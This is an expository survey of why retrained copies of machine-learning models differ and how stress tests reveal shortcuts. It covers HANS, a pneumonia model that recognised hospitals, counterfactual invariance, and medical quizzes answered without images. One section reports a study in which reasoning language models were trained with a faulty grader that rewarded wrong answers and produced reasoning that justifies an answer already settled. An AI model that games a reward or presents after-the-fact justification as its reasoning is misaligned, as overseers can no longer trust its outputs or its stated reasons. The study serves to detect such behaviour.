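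### Does every copy need its own test?

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one particular trained model. If retraining with a new random seed can change the result while the held-out score stays the same, one model passing the test does not guarantee that the next will.

How much the differences between copies matter depends on the pass mark. If a contract requires 20% accuracy on pixelated images, about 45% of ResNet-50 copies would pass, given their mean of 19.7% and standard deviation of 2.4 points and assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. Testing one copy would then be a poor way to predict whether another passes. If the contract requires 50%, practically every copy fails, and one test is enough to reject the training procedure. Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, much more than the differences between copies, so ResNet-50's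 poor performance on pixelated images can be attributed to the procedure even if only one copy was tested.

Finding out how far the average lies from the pass mark requires testing several copies. Running a stress test usually takes far fewer resources than training a model, so it makes sense to test the copy that people will use, and to test again after retraining. A hospital that receives an updated model with the same held-out score should not assume that the old stress-test results still apply.

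Researchers who compare training methods also need several copies. If they train one ResNet-50 with each of two equally good methods, the difference between the two scores on pixelated images has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a new method could easily appear to gain three points by luck.

Training many copies of a model and keeping the one with the best held-out score is unlikely to avoid the problem. Jordan tested this with 60,000 copies of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The copies that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. Choosing by a stress test can work better, because the differences between copies there are only partly due to chance, but the best copy on one stress test may be ordinary on another.

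### Were the tests too extreme?

The largest spread in the ImageNet experiment comes from images so badly pixelated that the average copy gets four out of five wrong. A critic could say that there is no reason to expect models to agree on such images, and that the disagreement matters little in practice.

Jordan's experiments allow a fairer assessment, because they separate real differences between copies from luck on a particular test set. Let εᵢ be the share of copies that get test image i wrong. If each copy's errors on different images were independent, like tosses of unequal coins, the variance of the copies' scores on n images would be

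(1/n²) × Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Any variance beyond this amount, after a tiny correction for the size of the test set, estimates how much the copies' true accuracy varies. On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points, compared with the 0.145 that luck alone would produce. The difference between the variances implies a true standard deviation of 0.033 points.

Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The table gives the estimated true standard deviation of their accuracy.

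| Test images | True spread, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet collected again by the same procedure | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many drawings | 0.181 |
| Sketches | 0.257 |

The objection is therefore half right. Copies' accuracy varies about five times as much on ordinary photographs of household objects as on ImageNet, so the effect is not limited to degraded images. But a spread of 0.179 points is still small, and about 95% of copies would fall within 0.35 points of the average. ResNet-50's spread on ObjectNet was similar, at 0.2 points. A developer who expects shifts of this kind has little reason to worry about the seed, at least for average accuracy.

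However, two copies of a model with the same average score on ObjectNet can fail on different objects. The retinal and BERT experiments are also harder to dismiss as extreme, because clinics buy new cameras and people write about nurses and engineers.

### Larger models and more pretraining

Models that have learned from more data can still differ by seed. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned pretrained image models on ImageNet with different seeds. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and the best and worst were about 0.5 points apart. The scores varied much less than in his CIFAR-10 experiments, but Picard still found the gap surprisingly large because researchers often treat a half-point improvement on ImageNet as publishable. Jordan's analysis suggests that much of such a gap is luck on the test set and would not carry over to new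 images.

BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test in the table above. Its spread was a third as large as ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more than twice as large on low-contrast images, perhaps partly because ResNet-50 got so few low-contrast images right that its scores had little room to vary. The BiT copies shared their pretraining, so the table doesn't include any variation that a new pretraining run would add.

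A larger model can be less stable than a smaller one on ordinary data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The true standard deviation across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Jordan regards the larger model's instability as a fault in its fine-tuning, and earlier researchers had suggested remedies such as a lower learning rate and longer training. The result is therefore not evidence that size itself causes instability.

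### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Pythia, a family of small language models with public training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new copies, each trained with a different random seed, to the original model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was largely stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and a developer would have noticed both from sudden jumps in their training error.

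The copies agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, two copies with a kappa of 0.5 give the same answer on 62.5% of questions.

Gender bias scores varied widely between the copies, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks with few or poor items. The same doubt applies to the range from 0.3 to 0.7 in the BERT experiment. The models did respond differently to those sentences, but their ranking might change with another set of sentences about occupations.

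Copies of larger models seem to agree more with each other. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of five Pythia copies at each size. Early in training, when the copies began to use context, their predictions diverged even though each copy was getting better at predicting text. The larger models' predictions later became more similar again, but the smallest models' never did. Predictions converged most on common words and function words such as "the". On rare words, the copies differed more after training than before it. Stress tests often concentrate on rare inputs, so failures found in one copy may not appear in another.

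Other results are more reassuring. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training set-up. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and 90% of the gaps were at most 0.160. Gaps tended to be larger for phenomena that the models had learned less well. However, three seeds can easily miss a rare bad copy of a model.

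Models that behave alike may also work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Copies of the 14-million-parameter model improved similarly at the task, but their most important attention heads (components that bring in information from other words) were in different layers. An explanation of how one copy works may therefore not fit another copy that passes the same tests.

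Fine-tuning the same model with different random seeds can also produce models that differ in safety. In the most extreme case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with about a billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though random choices in generating the answers may have contributed to the difference. Every fine-tuned model was more harmful than the one it started from, whatever the seed. An earlier study, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, found a similar problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models that performed alike on familiar data gave very different scores to the answers of the model they were used to train, and the pretraining seed had a large influence.

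The largest spread comes from an artificial task. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 copies of a small transformer on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without showing the copies the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each copy to calculate the angle between two lines that connect cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the stress test mixed the two groups.

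The copies' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Ordinary scores were little help in predicting which copies would fail. Of the 27 copies with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that did well on mixed cities. Copies that failed the stress test fitted the familiar kind of question as well as those that passed. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

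To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor copies to match a good copy's internal representation of the cities, and continued to train for this match during fine-tuning. The poor copies' accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they instead trained a poor copy to imitate the good copy's outputs on the pretraining text, its accuracy stayed at 0.07. The outputs had been similar from the start, so the poor copies' deficiency was in their representation. This is unusually direct evidence that models can agree on ordinary data and still differ internally in ways that affect a later task.

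Yang and Park found smaller differences in real language models than in the six-layer network trained only on data about cities. Accuracy on unfamiliar questions that combine two facts ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across copies of Pythia-160M and from 0.30 to 0.54 across copies of Pythia-410M. The range was wider for the larger model, so the convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found in next-word predictions does not seem to extend to every task. The two outlier runs of Pythia-410M may account for part of the wider range.

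Evidence about much larger models is scarce because repeated training runs are expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) observes that researchers rarely compare seeds even when they only fine-tune a large model. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds, but their creators have not released the checkpoints. Published comparisons between seeds are hard to find for the leading models of 2026. A user who finds a failure in one of these models usually cannot tell whether another training run would have produced it too.

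## How a stress test detects a shortcut

Researchers often explain a failed stress test by saying that the model has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on held-out data but fails where the intended rule would still work. The pneumothorax model that seemed to look for chest drains is a likely example. But a low score alone does not show which rule a model follows, so a claim that it learned a shortcut also needs an argument.

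### Stars, moons and four levels of rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts by sorting decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every rule that turns an input into an answer, including useless ones. Within it are the rules that fit the training examples, some of which overfit and fail on new examples from the same source. A smaller set of rules also works on held-out examples from that source. This set includes both shortcuts, which fail when the data change, and the intended rule, which keeps working.

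"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so they contain fewer white pixels. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, position or number of white pixels, and testing it on held-out pictures with the same patterns can't show which rule it uses.

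| Rule | Held-out pictures | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Works | Works | Works |
| Position | Works | Fails | Works |
| Number of white pixels | Works | Works | Fails |

When Geirhos and colleagues removed the link between position and label, the network's accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that it had learned to use position to predict the label. They add that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

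People call the position rule a shortcut because they expect a classifier of stars and moons to go by shape, not because anything in the training pictures makes shape the correct rule. A developer who wanted to sort pictures by layout would call the shape rule the shortcut.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why training can favour a shortcut. If training selects the simplest rule that fits the examples, it will select a shortcut whenever the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule. The paper proves that a language model can solve held-out reasoning problems perfectly and still fail when given one step of such a problem in isolation. During training, the model could read the answer to that step from the surrounding text, so it never had to learn to work it out.

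### From errors to a rule

The argument from a failed test to a shortcut has four steps:

1. The intended rule and the shortcut agree on held-out data.
2. They disagree on the stress test.
3. The model's errors on the stress test are the ones the shortcut predicts.
4. So the model relies on the shortcut.

The conclusion is the best explanation of the errors and not a logical consequence of them. How good an explanation it is depends on a ratio,

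P(the model's answers, if it follows the shortcut) / P(the same answers, if something else is wrong).

A model can follow a shortcut and still score well on held-out data because the shortcut often leads to the correct answer there, though rarely on every item. If the shortcut gets 70% of held-out items right and the model gets 95%, the model must be using other information too, so saying that it "relies on" the shortcut can only mean that the shortcut decides some of its answers.

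How the rules disagree on the stress test also matters. With stars and moons in random positions, the position rule is right about half the time, but so is a network that guesses because the pictures are unfamiliar. A better test would put every star where the moons used to be, and vice versa. The position rule would then always be wrong, while a guessing network would still be right about half the time. The probability of getting 20 such pictures wrong in a row by guessing is about one in a million.

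A tester also has to examine the errors, because a model can fail for a reason other than the suspected one. In the negation test, most of the wrong answers were "neutral", not the "contradiction" that the suspected shortcut predicts. Even when the errors match, a second shortcut may predict the same ones. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) trained a classifier on a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. In a second collection, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words, the classifier called 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, although only half were. These errors match a length shortcut, but another shortcut may explain them too.

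Haroon concluded that the classifier treated long articles as fake. This rule predicts the errors, but other rules do too. For example, the real articles in the first collection were mostly short reports in the style of a news agency, and a classifier that labeled only that style as real would also have labeled nearly everything in the second collection as fake.

Haroon also cut every article in the first collection to at most 50 words and retrained the classifier. Its held-out F1 score barely changed, from 0.929 to 0.922. This doesn't show whether the classifier relied on length, because real articles averaged 35 words and many were probably still shorter than the fake ones after the cut. Haroon also did not test the retrained classifier on the second collection. A more informative test would have been to shorten the articles in the second collection and check whether the original classifier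 labeled more of them as real.

Psychologists have long had the same problem with shortcuts in animal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. When the researchers controlled for smell, the apparent skill disappeared.

### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a test that comes close to the ideal. They suspected that language-inference models trained on MNLI answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. They also suspected two narrower versions of this rule. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and each suspected rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs that test it and the wrong answer for the other half. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

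| Suspected rule: a premise entails ... | Pair for which the rule is wrong | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical part of it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

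HANS has only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but far below 50% on the HANS pairs where the suspected rules give the wrong answer. Three older models scored 11% or less on those pairs, and confusion would not produce scores so far below 50%.

McCoy and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They generated the pairs from 30 templates, choosing words that avoided absurd hypotheses such as "The book read the student." Where a template depended on how a verb can be used, they chose verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each relevant construction. They also tested people on some of the pairs. Three linguists got 97% right and 95 online workers got 76%, so some pairs are hard. But the workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so their errors were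 not biased towards "entailment" like the models' errors.

The training data make the shortcut plausible. In MNLI, 2,158 training pairs support the word rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. However, the 2,419 pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, so the word rule in this strict form cannot be how BERT reached 84%. HANS tests the models only on cases where every word of the hypothesis is in the premise.

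Even then, BERT did not follow the rule strictly. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object swapped places, but it got 39% right on pairs like the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor".

The controls do not rule out one other explanation. In every HANS pair, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, so a model that answers "entailment" to any short, simple pair would make the same errors as a model that follows the word rule. The test could tell the two apart by adding short pairs whose hypothesis contains a word missing from the premise, since only the first model would still answer "entailment". One such pair is the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The judge paid the doctor".

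McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs of the same kinds to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% on every part of HANS. To test whether it had just memorised the templates, they retrained it with some kinds of pairs left out, and the results were mixed. When the added pairs included passives that do not entail the hypothesis but none that do, BERT misclassified every passive that does entail it. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

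Newer models have long since replaced all of these. Published HANS scores for the leading models of 2026 are scarce, but *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports that eight large language models scored 93% to 98% on new inference items written to avoid the best-known cues.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of scans labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from the same two places and 0.815 on the Indiana scans.

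The suspected shortcut is to recognise the hospital. Let p be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and q the share of other scans that come from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, and ignores everything else, has

AUC = pq + ½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = (p + q)/2,

because pairs of scans from the same hospital are ties and count as half. Here p is 0.915 and q is 0.799, which gives about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the held-out scans. A rule that never looks for pneumonia would thus have seemed quite good at detecting it.

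The hospital is also easy to recognise from a scan. A separate network trained to do this was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place on the patient, visible in the corner of the image, but most regions of a scan were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The pneumonia model could therefore have used this shortcut, though this result doesn't show that it did.

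The model's AUCs within each hospital are better evidence, at only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The joint AUC is an average over all pairs of a scan with pneumonia and a scan without it. In about 73% of these pairs, the pneumonia scan is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. For the average to reach 0.931, the model must have ranked at least 98% of these mixed pairs correctly, as a model that recognises hospitals would. However, most Mount Sinai scans came from hospital patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so their pneumonia may have been easier to tell from a healthy NIH scan.

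These figures also change the meaning of the drop in Indiana. The model's 0.815 there is slightly higher than its score within either of the training hospitals. It was not worse at reading X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 had overstated how well it could read X-rays anywhere. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its true AUC could be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients. In every set, half the patients came from each training hospital and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. Only the division of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed.

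| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The score at the training hospitals rose whichever hospital had more of the cases. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai could explain the rise when Mount Sinai had more cases, but not when the other hospital did, so this experiment is strong evidence that the models used the hospital to make their predictions. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the margins of error on the scores of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

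*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports similar problems in systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Using methods that estimate what in an image influences a model's output, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues attribute this to how developers collected the training data. In the extreme case where every positive scan comes from one hospital and every negative scan from another, p and q are both 1, and the hospital alone gives a perfect AUC.

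One data set can also contain several shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each respond to one known property of an image. If such a network could separate the COVID-19 scans in a collection from the other scans, that property was a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but neither was in three other collections. If a model trained on COVIDx fails at a new hospital, a tester cannot tell from the failure alone which of these properties the model used.

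DeGrave and colleagues warn that a good score on external data does not prove that a model relies on signs of the disease. In the Mount Sinai data, a network could distinguish scans of ward patients from emergency-department scans without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Many hospitals use particular scanners for their sickest patients, so a model that recognises those scanners could do well at a new hospital too.

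### What it means to ignore a cue

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give an exact definition of a model that does not use a given shortcut. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, such as the genre of a film when the task is to predict a reviewer's rating from the text. Write X(z) for the review as it would have been if the genre had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

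f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

for practically every review. An invariance test checks a few such pairs. Nobody can check them all, because each reviewer wrote only one version, and a tester who replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" is only approximating the review that someone would have written about a romance.

Developers therefore cannot train directly for invariance without such pairs. But an invariant model's predictions show a statistical pattern in ordinary data. Developers can add a training penalty that pushes a model towards this pattern. Veitch and colleagues' main finding is that the right penalty depends on how the data arose.

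In the film example, the reviewer's opinion causes the text. Suppose that 80% of romances and 40% of horror films get good ratings. A perfect model that ignores genre will predict good ratings at these same rates. A penalty that pushes the two rates together would penalize correct predictions. The correct penalty compares the genres only among films with the same true rating, so that the prediction f(X) is independent of the genre Z given the true rating Y.

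Now suppose the task is to predict whether readers will mark a product review as helpful, and the review's sentiment should not matter. The text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Imagine that all book reviews are positive, all clothing reviews are negative, and half of each are detailed. Readers mark every book review as helpful, but a clothing review only if it is detailed. A model that detects only detail ignores sentiment, and it predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. The correct penalty compares these overall rates, so the prediction f(X) should be independent of the sentiment Z.

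The film penalty would do harm here. Among the reviews that readers marked as helpful, the model predicts "helpful" for all the negative ones but only half the positive ones. The penalty would count this difference against the model, although the model already ignores sentiment. To choose the right penalty, a developer needs to know why sentiment and votes are correlated. Even with helpfulness votes, the film penalty can be the right one if the correlation came from how the reviews were selected.

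Experiments with BERT supported this. In one, the model predicted whether a product was clothing from text that the product's category had influenced. Training with the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than training without a penalty. In MNLI, online workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, so the label caused the text. Only the penalty that matches this causal direction improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of pairs, when pairs were grouped by label and the presence of a negation word.

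Even the right penalty does not guarantee invariance, because it constrains only averages. If a change of genre would turn ten predictions from good to bad and ten others from bad to good, the rates would stay the same. Enforcing invariance can also discard useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether such a link counts as spurious.

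### Planted shortcuts

Researchers rarely know which shortcuts a model could have used in natural data, so they can test their methods by planting one. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, writing "thexxxxx" for "the" in some of them, so that the spelling predicted the review's score in the training data. They then switched the spelling in each test review and counted how often the model's answer changed. The matching penalty reduced this to 1.4% of reviews. The mismatched penalty reached 2.8% at best, and strong versions of it badly damaged ordinary accuracy.

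Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted shortcuts for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some prompts began with the correct answer, attributed to a Stanford professor. The researchers also trained one model on maths problems whose index numbers were the correct answers, and another with a faulty grader that accepted any number divisible by 5.

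For the hints, they classed a response as shortcut reasoning if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. Only the hint changes between the two prompts, so no other shortcut can explain a consistent difference, though chance can explain single cases. A model that solves a problem half the time, with or without the hint, will be right with it and wrong without it in a quarter of comparisons.

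They then tried to recognise these responses without removing the hint. After each step of the reasoning, they measured how far the model had already settled on a final answer, using the spread of its probabilities over possible answers. In shortcut responses it tended to settle early, and the rest of the reasoning justified the answer it had already reached. The maths experiments used only hard problems to bring out shortcuts. This also helps here, because early certainty could be reasonable on an easy problem.

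For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, this measure separated shortcut responses from others in maths with an AUC of 0.784 for the professor's hint and 0.874 for the index numbers. On programming questions with the professor's hint, the AUC was only 0.637. GPT-4o, which judged the maths responses by reading their reasoning, did worse on both hints. Its F1 scores were 0.641 for the professor's hint and 0.622 for the index numbers, compared with 0.732 and 0.904 for this measure.

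A detector that works for one planted shortcut can fail badly for another. Zhang and colleagues also tried tracking the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This method had an AUC of 0.947 for the index numbers but only 0.100 for the faulty grader, far worse than guessing. The index numbers lead a model to the correct answer early, while the faulty grader rewards wrong answers. In real use, nobody knows beforehand which kind of shortcut to expect.

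### Shortcut or memorised item?

A language model can also do well on a public test because its training data contained the items. Like a shortcut, memorisation produces right answers without the intended reasoning. The two need different remedies, because new items written in the old style prevent the model from reciting memorised answers but still allow it to use shortcuts.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, from November 2026, uses this difference to explain why models still answer many MNLI items correctly after a program has deleted all the nouns. It measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives,

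R = 100 × (score on altered items − chance) / (score on ordinary items − chance).

If memorisation were responsible, models should handle items better when the text was in their training data. The researchers searched the OLMo models' public training data for the text of the test items. Across four open models, they then made 80 comparisons between items with and without a match. Only 7 comparisons showed a clear difference, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

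The new items gave more direct evidence, since no model could have seen them. When the program removed nouns, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their advantage on new items in MNLI's style, but 37% to 57% on items without its cues. MNLI's strongest known cues are small words such as "not" and "never". When the program kept only nouns and verbs, which removes these words, the seven models tested this way kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). Unlike memorisation, reliance on the small words can explain this reversal.

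The result has limits. A single volunteer checked most of the new items, and the hypotheses in the two styles differed in length as well as in cues. The commercial models' training data are secret, so these models may have memorised MNLI. Also, a model that relies on a cue when the nouns are missing does not necessarily use it when the sentence is complete. The models scored 93% to 98% on complete items without the cues, which shows that they did not need the cues there.

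### What a pass rules out

A model that passes a stress test for one shortcut may still be using another. For example, a network that counts white pixels would pass a test that puts stars and moons in random positions, and would fail only if someone also varied their size. Passing the position test shows that position does not determine the network's answers on pictures like those in the test, but the network may still not be using shape. A copy trained with a different random seed might also rely on a different feature.

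A cue can also influence a model without changing its answers. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, which differed only in an irrelevant detail or in the units of a quantity. A computer algebra program proved that the difference could not affect the answer. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 36 joules for all four floor areas, so it would pass an invariance test. But it gave this answer almost three times as high a probability with a floor of 10 square metres as with one of 80.

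Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first version and any other. Of the 140 problems in the main comparison, 50% were sensitive for Qwen and 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer, such as 6.9 beside a correct answer of 6.928. Some of this may be harmless, since 6.9 is correct to two significant figures and the model might only have been rounding.

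The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict, from Qwen's internal state before it answered, whether a problem would be sensitive. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.760. A similar classifier that used only the uncertainty in the model's next word reached 0.727, a difference within the margin of error, so using the internal state predicted sensitivity little better than using the output probabilities.

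## Removing the information an answer should need

The floor area in those physics problems should not affect the answer. A tester can also delete information that should be necessary to answer a question. If the model still gets many of the questions right, it must have another way to reach the answers.

Let V be the deleted part of a test item, such as an X-ray, and T the text that remains. The best accuracy anyone could reach from the text alone is

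E[max over y of P(Y = y | T)],

which is the average chance of being right for someone who always picks the most probable answer given the text. If the text gave nothing away and each of k options were correct equally often, this would be 1/k. A model that scores clearly above 1/k without V therefore shows that the text contains some information about the answers. A score of 1/k shows less, since a better guesser might find a clue that this model missed.

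### Missing premises and missing photographs

In language inference, the tester deletes the premise and leaves only the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether "A man is asleep" follows from a sentence they have not read, so a classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It gave the right label for about 67% of SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MultiNLI, and for about 53% of MultiNLI. Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets that year and did clearly better than the most common label on six.

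The online workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that revealed the labels. When asked for a contradiction, for example, they often used the word "nobody" or described someone as sleeping. A classifier that never sees a premise cannot be doing inference, so these scores reflect patterns in the datasets. They don't show whether a model that receives both sentences uses the same cues.

Models could also answer many questions about photographs without seeing the photograph. On the large collection that Antol and colleagues published in 2015, always answering "yes" scored about 30%. A network that received only the question scored about 50%, and adding the photograph raised this to only about 58%. Goyal and colleagues later found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". They paired many of the collection's questions with a second, similar photograph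 that had a different answer, so a model that ignored the photograph would get at least one of the two wrong.

### Medical quizzes without the images

The test matters most when people treat a score as evidence that a model can read medical images. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested five models on 298 radiology questions but did not repeat the questions without the images, so it could not isolate how much the images contributed to the scores.

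In 2025, researchers ran this check on six models that accept both text and images. They used 1,141 quiz questions from the medical journal JAMA and 743 from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that they judged impossible to answer without the image. Each of these has five options, so guessing would score 20%. The table shows the percentage of right answers with and without the image.

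| Model | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | 175 questions, with | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |
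| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.2 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 25.3 | – | – |

(DeepSeek-VL2's 33.2% comes from a larger set of 947 NEJM questions, so its two NEJM scores are not strictly comparable.)

The JAMA scores hardly depend on the images because most of the questions can be answered from the text, according to clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the team. Diagnosing a patient from a written history is useful, but it does not involve reading a scan.

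GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right without seeing any of the images, while guessing would get about 35 right. The probability of getting that many right by luck is less than one in a million. But GPT-5 got 116 right with the images, so they clearly helped it.

### Allowing for guesses

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with the images removed from six benchmarks, three of them medical. Its mirage score is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks.

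These percentages overstate the problem because the mirage score doesn't correct for guessing. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 75% there with images, and 50% without them by guessing at random, has a mirage score of 67% even though it used no information from the text. Subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing, as in the experiment with deleted nouns, gives a fairer measure.

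The table applies this to MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of 2,000 medical questions with five options, using the counts that Asadi and colleagues report.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The corrected figures are still high for a test that is supposed to need pictures, and they differ more between models. Asadi and colleagues write that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. But in their own counts for this test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run.

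### Where the extra right answers come from

A score above chance has at least four possible sources, and each calls for a different follow-up test.

| Source | Follow-up test | Result if this source is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Sound inference from the text | Delete the case description too | The score falls to chance |
| Base rates (some answers are common) | Balance the items so that each answer is right equally often | The score falls to chance |
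| Cues in the options | Show the options without the question | The score stays above chance |
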